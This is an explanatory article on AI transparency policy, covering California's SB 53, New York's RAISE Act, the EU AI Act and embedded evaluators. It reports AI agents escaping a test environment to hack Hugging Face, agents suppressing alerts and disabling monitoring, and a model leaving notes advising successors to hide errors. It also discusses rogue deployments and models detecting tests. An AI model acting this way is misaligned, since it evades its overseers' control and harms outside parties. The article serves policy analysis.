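# Making transformative AI systems transparent to rivals and regulators: the policies and the obstacles

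## What transparency means here, and who would be looking

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means that people outside a company or other developer can learn something about what the developer has built, how, and what it plans to do with it. Those with reason to look include regulators, independent testers, competing companies and rival states. Some researchers add other AI systems to the list.

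The stakes are highest for what researchers call transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, a system qualifies if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It also qualifies if it could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016 or more than half of its wages. AI-based surveillance and autonomous weapons count too if they drive a change of that size. A transformative system need not match people at everything, and one that greatly sped up a few important sciences would qualify.

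*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, partly because it is unclear what would make a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". Legislators cannot easily write a duty that begins when such a change does, so laws on advanced AI tend to rely on things that can be counted.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems. In its section on commitment and transparency, Clifton posed the question behind this subject, asking which policies could make greater transparency between transformative AI systems more likely to succeed, "to the extent that this is desirable". Clifton also asked about path dependencies,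 or early choices that are hard to reverse later, and suspected that engineers must settle some things at the start if such systems are to be able to examine each other's workings. Making some aspects of a system visible to its counterparts, Clifton suggested, may determine which peaceful ways of bargaining remain available.

The doubt about whether transparency is desirable is serious, because a party that knows its rivals are watching may have more reason to commit to a dangerous threat. Clifton's question was about making the AI systems themselves transparent, but since 2025 legislatures and companies have taken up the related question of how to make developers transparent, through statutes and contracts with outside evaluators.

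### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is the organisation that trains it. The model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network text and other data, measures how far its output is from the target, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the model for good answers. The final weights are stored in a file, so anyone who copies that file has the model.

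All this takes large numbers of specialised chips. Developers call the work compute and measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. US state laws on frontier AI set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. Compute is a crude guide to what a model can do, but chips are easier to count than ideas because they are physical objects that draw a lot of power. During training, the developer also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An inspector can use a series of checkpoints to retrace how the model developed.

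Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, while they work out an answer. People can read this text, unlike the model's weights, but it may not accurately reflect what produced the answer. Developers also use models inside the company, often before public release, and a rule that takes effect only at release does not cover this internal deployment. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that outsiders will find it even harder to judge a rival's capabilities once developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer.

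### What there is to see, and who would see it

A developer could open up six rather different things, and each would leave an outsider with something still to find out.

| What a developer could show | What an outsider could learn | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything needed to run the model and test it | What the model will do in situations nobody has tried |
| Training process, including data and checkpoints | What the developer tried to teach the model, and how | Whether the model learned what the developer intended |
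| Compute | The rough scale of a project | How well the developer used its chips |
| Test results | What the model did under particular conditions | Whether the developer chose good tests and reported all of them |
| Internal deployment | Which unreleased models are at work, and on what | Whether staff would notice if one of them misbehaved |
| Plans and commitments, such as a safety framework (a developer's published rules on assessing and limiting severe risks) | What the developer says it will do | Whether it will still do it when the cost rises |

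The value of transparency depends on who receives the information. Members of the public can read a document and object to it, but they can rarely test its claims. A regulator can demand answers and punish false ones, if its staff can recognise them. An independent evaluator may get much closer. An embedded evaluator, for instance, works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, but may need the company's permission to enter and to publish. A competing company that learns of a better training method can adopt it. A rival state might do the same, and it can also use its intelligence services to check what it hears. Another AI system could also be an observer, since two programs could in principle read each other's code directly.

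The choice of inspector matters when the parties are states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the party making a claim the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. A Prover may trust a third party more than its rival not to steal information or tamper with equipment. But a third-party Verifier may take longer to set up, and it lacks a major state's intelligence capabilities. One compromise would be a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A government could then learn a great deal about a foreign project without the public in either country learning anything.

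### Disclosure and verification

Disclosure is telling others something about a system, whether or not they can check it. Verification is a procedure that lets one party check another's claim without having to trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, with an evaluation result and a training compute figure as examples. It reserves the term "treaty-grade" for checks whose conclusions would hold even if the audited party took every opportunity to cut corners and deceive.

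The distinction predates the current laws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) asked how far developers can make claims that others can assess, and treated trust as something developers earn by supplying evidence for their claims. It also warned that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development.

Suppose a company reports that its new model was tested and could not help someone build a weapon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such self-reported results as highly feasible within a year, but as providing "very little confidence" on their own. The company might have tested a different model from the one it sells, picked a test unlikely to reveal the ability, or misreported the score.

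Cryptography can help show that the model in use is the one that was tested. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner should not be able to tamper with, could take the hash of the weights during the test and again when the model is in use. If the two match, customers are getting the model that the testers saw, though the match doesn't show that the test was good. An inspector could also tie that model to a particular training run by re-running parts of the training and comparing hashes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that this method was one to four years away, and left open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough or new ones are needed.

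*Position* (2026) would extend the method to a developer's records generally. The developer or an accredited third party would sign a file containing hashes of the datasets, the evaluation metrics and the audit documents. Independent auditors could then issue attestations, or formal statements of fact, that refer to the same hashes. A regulator would have to trust the chain of signatures but could stop relying on the developer's word. That seems a real improvement, but mostly against tampering and substitution, since signing a poor measurement does not make it more accurate. The proposal treats signed records as a minimum that audits and spot checks should build on.

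Checking disclosures also takes expertise. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares them with food labels. The two US agencies that oversee food labels have large staffs of expert scientists, but verifying a significant number of products still costs too much. The agencies that would have to investigate misleading statements about training data have few AI experts, if any, so the work may fall to whoever sues the developer. The paper concludes that lawmakers should not demand disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create the means of verifying them. An unchecked statement still has some use because it puts the developer on record, and a court can act if someone later discovers that the developer lied.

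Even when experts carry it out, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose information a rival could exploit. This problem is known as the transparency-security trade-off.

### Why rivals who cannot see each other may fight

The case for transparency between rivals draws on the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states fight when both sides lose something by fighting and so should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. He argued that essentially two things can stop them. Each side may have private information about its strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or the sides may be unable to commit credibly to keeping a bargain. Fearon also considered stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing because states can usually compensate each other or draw lots.

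Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. If each believes it would win with probability 0.8, each expects 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 from a war and won't accept less than 60 in a settlement. Together they demand at least 120, but there is only 100 to share, so no division satisfies both. This example adapts one of Fearon's, with different odds.

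If both states learn that the true odds are 0.6 to 0.4, the stronger expects 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from fighting and the weaker expects 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. Their minimum demands add up to 60, and any division that gives the stronger state between 40 and 80 leaves both at least as well off as a war would. The remaining 40 is the combined cost of the war they avoid. With these costs, a deal that both would accept exists unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.4. If the odds are really even, two states that each put their chances at 0.65 are both too hopeful but could still settle.

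Talking is not enough to show each side how strong the other is, because each also wants favorable terms. A state that could win concessions by claiming to be strong would do so whether or not it was true, so the other side learns nothing from the claim. Fearon illustrates this with the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about how its army had improved. It could not use that knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. In the terms used above, disclosure could have helped Japan only with verification, which would have given away its secret.

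More information does not solve commitment problems, however. Suppose both states know that the odds of winning a war are 0.6 to 0.4 today and will be 0.9 to 0.1 in a year. By then the weaker state would expect 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 from a war, so the stronger one could demand the whole territory and get it. Any share the stronger state offers now may last only a year. If a year's possession is worth less to the weaker state than the 20 it expects from fighting now, it will fight now. It would do so even with perfect information, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Transparency might still help a little if it let one side see a breach coming and somebody were able to respond in time.

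*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both mechanisms to national AI programmes. States can estimate a rival's data centres fairly well from satellite images, but it is far harder to find out which algorithms run in them or what the resulting models can do. Commitment is a problem because the first country to build an AI far beyond human ability might gain so large an advantage that nobody could hold it to earlier promises. The essay tentatively concludes that more shared knowledge probably lowers the risk of war, though a state might be more alarmed by what it learns. The argument relies on analogy with older conflicts, since there has been no AI war to test it against. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI with broadly human capabilities, and expects failures of information to be especially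 likely there because such systems are hard to measure and interpret.

### Six views and four questions

People who share these worries still disagree about how much a developer should show, to whom and by what means. Their positions fall into roughly six views:

- The law should make developers disclose how they assess and limit severe risks.
- Independent evaluators should work inside the companies, with access close to that of the staff.
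- Rival states should verify each other's computing, since chips are the part of an AI project that outsiders can most easily count.
- Rivals should share all their AI research, so that none of them has a hidden lead to fear.
- Secrecy is safer, because what a developer reveals can help thieves and competitors.
- AI systems should be able to inspect each other, so that each can check what the other has committed itself to.

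Four questions divide them:

- Can one party check a claim without learning the secret behind it?
- Does knowing how far a rival has got make a race safer, or more frantic?
- Do companies disclose what counts against them?
- Can someone with full access to a model tell what it will do?

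## The view that the law should make developers disclose

Researchers do not agree on how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or on which safeguards work, so supporters of disclosure laws argue that a legislature might well choose the wrong safety method if it prescribed one now. They want it instead to require each developer to publish its own method, follow it and tell the truth about it.

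Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for mandatory disclosure in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It proposed an interim rule for the largest developers only, with possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research and capital spending. Those developers would publish a safety framework and certify that they were following it, and lying about compliance would be illegal. With each new model they would also publish a system card, which summarises how they tested the model and what they found.

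Anthropic expected the law to impose little burden because it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks. The law would mainly stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as their models became more powerful. Anthropic had an interest in such a law, since one modelled on its own practice would require little change from it and would bind competitors that disclosed less.

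The ban on lying would also help employees. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, and a company that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking the law. If it were illegal for a company to falsely claim that it follows its policy, an employee who reported the false claim could rely on whistleblower laws.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, made a fuller case at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. They compared AI developers with energy companies, which did not fully share with policymakers what they knew about the climate effects of their products. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers explain what they do and independent parties check it. They often preferred publication to private reporting because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice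 harms before a government with few staff does. They also expected competition to help, because if companies publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that does less than its rivals will stand out.

They answered concerns about the burden of disclosure by arguing that companies already produce most of the information for their own use, that publishing facts competitors already know does little harm, and that more sensitive material can go to the government alone. They also argued that the industry's habits were so immature that companies could disclose more without giving up much security or commercial advantage. That judgement was about 2025, and it should become less true as companies publish more, because they will probably start with the disclosures that give up the least.

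In the United States, forcing a company to disclose information can also violate the First Amendment. Bommasani and colleagues noted that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. The amount of compute used in training probably fits that description, but a company's estimate of the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe fits it less well.

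### How California's SB 53 works

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said SB 53 turned voluntary commitments into common rules for competing developers. The three academics who led the expert report said the law moved towards their principles (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Newsom hoped it would be a model for laws elsewhere while the country had no federal standard (*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, 2025).

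*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines two groups of companies. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a general-purpose model meant to use more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to this second group.

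The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
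- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

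Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. A smaller developer's report need only cover basic matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report, so companies that already publish one may have to change very little.

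A developer does not have to produce such a report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The government can therefore learn something about an unreleased model, but it relies on the developer's own summary.

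Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow: it covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

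Employees are the law's main check on what companies write. A developer may not silence or punish staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that it has broken the disclosure rules. The law does not list telling a journalist as a protected disclosure. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. In court, an employee must show that speaking up contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, though other employees keep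 their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which may reach $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish or report, make false statements or break their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

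### What the legislature took out

The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists what legislators removed to satisfy opponents. Earlier versions would have required independent audits from 2030, set the maximum penalty at $10 million and protected contractors who blew the whistle. The revenue threshold was once $100 million, the figure in Anthropic's proposal. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide whether to make them.

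The bill originally required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. The final law instead requires them to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Supporters can defend this as the arrangement that Bommasani and colleagues recommended for sensitive information. But Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that transparency often needs additional means of verification, and the law has few now that the audits have been removed. California has since passed a separate law, SB 813, which the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes as a framework for independent assessments.

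The committee described the final bill as "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. This limits how well outsiders can compare companies. Two frameworks will cover the same topics, but one company may define a dangerous biological ability by a test score and another by its staff's judgement, so a reader may not be able to tell which framework is safer.

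Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even this version. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations would have accepted it only with further amendments. Anthropic supported it, along with labour, civil society and AI safety groups.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the legislature passed it in 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, and the attorney general will be able to sue those that make false statements or fail to report. The act differs from SB 53 mainly in giving developers less time to report and in creating an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

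The European Union's AI Act is broader and gives the regulator much more power. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
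|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Revenue | More than $500 million for most duties | More than $500 million | No threshold |
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
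| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million.

European law also makes finer distinctions about who gets what information. The public gets a summary of the content a developer used for training. Companies that build products on the model get documentation of its abilities and limits. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for technical documentation covering the model's design, its training process and data, and the compute and energy it used. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, limit the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

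The act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Other companies must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

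Under that chapter, a developer gives the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a report on the risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. The Office receives these documents without any redactions made for the public. The public sees at most summaries, which the developer must publish only as far as needed to assess or limit systemic risks. European officials may therefore read far more about a model than Californian officials, while the European public may read less than the Californian law guarantees.

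The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading ones. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, which may include access to source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can therefore check what developers disclose, if the AI Office has enough staff to do it. SB 53, by contrast, does not authorise any Californian agency to test a model.

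### What the laws have produced so far

The published record comes mostly from California and consists of frameworks and model reports. Anthropic published its framework for SB 53, the state's new law, shortly before the law took effect, and said it had endorsed the bill because developers should be open about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The largest companies were already publishing similar documents, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the law, but the law has made it harder for them to stop.

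Most of what companies have filed with the state is not public. Incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from the public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to produce anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general will do the same for reports from employees. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from official publications how many incidents developers have reported.

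A dispute over a published framework began within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, said this was the first launch the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. It said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place and had therefore broken SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's report.

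The exchange exposes a weakness in making a company's own promises the legal standard. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so the law gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague wording. A company can also clarify an inconvenient promise around the time it begins to matter. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale internal deployment.

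In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wanted a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

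CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported claims of public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which depends on SB 53. The wording of SB 53 may help explain why. There were no reports of deaths or of damage near $1 billion, so the attack would count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether that happened, and whether the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", since its purpose was to measure hacking ability. The European Code of Practice has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which seems to fit this kind of attack better and requires an initial report within five days.

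In August, OpenAI asked California to close a gap in SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to bypass another organisation's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) was more careful, noting that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom had asked for harmony with federal and international rules without naming SB 53.

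Bonta's complaint also shows that disclosure can be useful apart from any penalties. According to the Associated Press, he cited OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also alleged that nobody outside could know the true extent of the company's violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office complained OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. Ten months after the country's first frontier transparency law took effect, the state was still using a subpoena and a lawsuit to try to get basic facts.

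### Companies as authors of their own account

Critics object that under a disclosure law the company still chooses the tests, summarises the results and decides what to black out. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* takes up a complaint by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that companies should not grade their own homework, and adds that they also write the grading standards. The group says companies tend not to keep safety commitments that get in the way of releasing a model.

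Supporters reply that a published promise at least gives critics something to hold a company to. The Midas Project could make its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published both a framework and a report on the model, which anyone could compare. Under SB 53, a breach of the framework is itself a violation, even if the company never lied about it. A company can defend a false statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the law offers no such defence for failing to follow its framework.

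Under SB 53, a developer may redact material only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company that hides a bad result as a trade secret must therefore keep evidence that a court might later order it to produce, and an employee who knows about the result can report it to the attorney general. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, so an investigator would presumably need a subpoena and some reason to suspect that the missing passage matters.

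This reply works best against dishonest companies. It does much less about a company that honestly runs a weak test and publishes the result, which would satisfy the law. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged a related worry, "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. They hoped that wide publication, clear standards and a definite plan for using the information would prevent it. SB 53 requires companies to publish but largely lets them set the standards.

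Several of the law's supporters have since called for more than disclosure. In 2025, Anthropic argued that transparency could provide the evidence for deciding whether further regulation was necessary. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments should require independent evaluation and have the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. These include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

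## The view that independent evaluators should work inside the companies

A developer can report honestly and still leave out whatever its staff failed to notice. Supporters of embedded evaluation therefore want outsiders to gather the evidence themselves, while the developer is training a model and using it internally, before any release.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made much of this case in a 2024 paper. Outside auditors then mostly had black-box access, which let them send a model questions and read its answers. Casper and colleagues argued for two further kinds. White-box access covers the weights and calculations inside the model, and outside-the-box access covers related material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, contributed to the paper. In a short note on it, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient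 for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Apollo argued that looking inside a model can help explain its behaviour, and so gives more confidence in claims that it is safe.

Suppose an auditor asks a model a thousand questions about making a dangerous virus and it refuses every time. The auditor still can't tell whether the model is able to answer. With the weights, the auditor could train a copy not to refuse and ask again. With the training data, the auditor could check whether it included the relevant papers. These checks take time, and outside reviewers have had anywhere from no time before a release to more than 20 working days.

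Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) brought the argument up to date in September. It lists three limits of testing only the final checkpoint:

- Some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment. A model might set up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm.
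- Models may recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

A model has already done something like corrupting its successor. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This is evidence that training records are worth reading, but since OpenAI found and published it itself, it is not evidence that only outsiders will read them properly.

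Apollo Research has also warned that internal models may have wide permissions to change code and run commands, and that a company may discover what these models can do by using them before testing them thoroughly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Apollo's example was the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that two frontier models carried out the attack and compromised four services in all. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably behind it.

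Apollo is right that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the attack happened earlier in development. But an embedded evaluator might not have caught it either. OpenAI's staff had access to the company's systems, and they did not trace the attack to their own agents until after the victim had gone public. An evaluator would have needed to be watching the right records at the right time. But evaluators who already worked there could have started investigating at once, without first negotiating for access.

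Evaluators inside OpenAI might also have learned about less famous cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta alleged in California's suit against OpenAI that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If he is right, the break-in became public because it had a victim outside the company, and someone inside would have had to find or report most of the other incidents.

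Apollo Research accepts that a developer's own engineers will always understand its training runs better than visitors will, but argues that detecting a deceptive model takes different skills from building a useful one. Detecting deception does not set one company's products apart from another's, so an outside group can gather the specialists and spread their work across several developers. This is worthwhile only if more than one developer cooperates. An outsider can also inspect confidential material and publish only a conclusion, which may make the developer's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. The public then has to trust the evaluator, so the terms on which it works matter a great deal.

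### METR's pilot with four companies

METR had tried a limited version of this before the break-in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought.
2. It answered METR's questions about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly progress was moving.
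3. METR combined these answers with its own tests and with published evidence. It also drew on an exercise at Anthropic in which an embedded tester played the part of an attacker.
4. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could reveal.
5. METR published one report on all four.

METR assessed companies rather than particular models, so it can repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a new release. It asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to stop, and it expected that to change within months.

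The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this an improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company that expected to look bad could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing it had ever taken part. The four that stayed may have been safer than any that left, or METR may have asked only those four. Readers cannot tell which from the report, so it would be risky to treat its findings as typical of the industry.

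The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some colourful details that supported its main claims were removed without readers being told. METR stood by its conclusions and stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to those conclusions. That is some reassurance, but readers cannot check METR's judgement.

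METR also depends on good relations with the companies it studies. It admitted that this made it slower to challenge redactions and that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator that needs companies to invite it back has an incentive to judge unflattering claims as weak. METR wanted later assessments to follow clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

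### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment.

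An agreement on the pace of AI development needs some way to find out what is happening inside each company, because a company that slows down while a rival secretly continues gives up its lead for nothing. Independent evaluators could provide part of that information and are a sensible place to start. They would need to see internal models and training runs, because a company can keep its public products unchanged while it privately develops more capable models.

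Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on how to make such evaluations credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control. A frontier developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
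- Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to go straight to the company's board, and any process for redacting their reports should have a time limit.
- They should have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
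- They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

These conditions address several of the weaknesses METR described in its pilot. An evaluator with secure funding would find it easier to challenge a redaction, and an evaluator required to disclose the terms of its access could tell readers that a company was free to withdraw.

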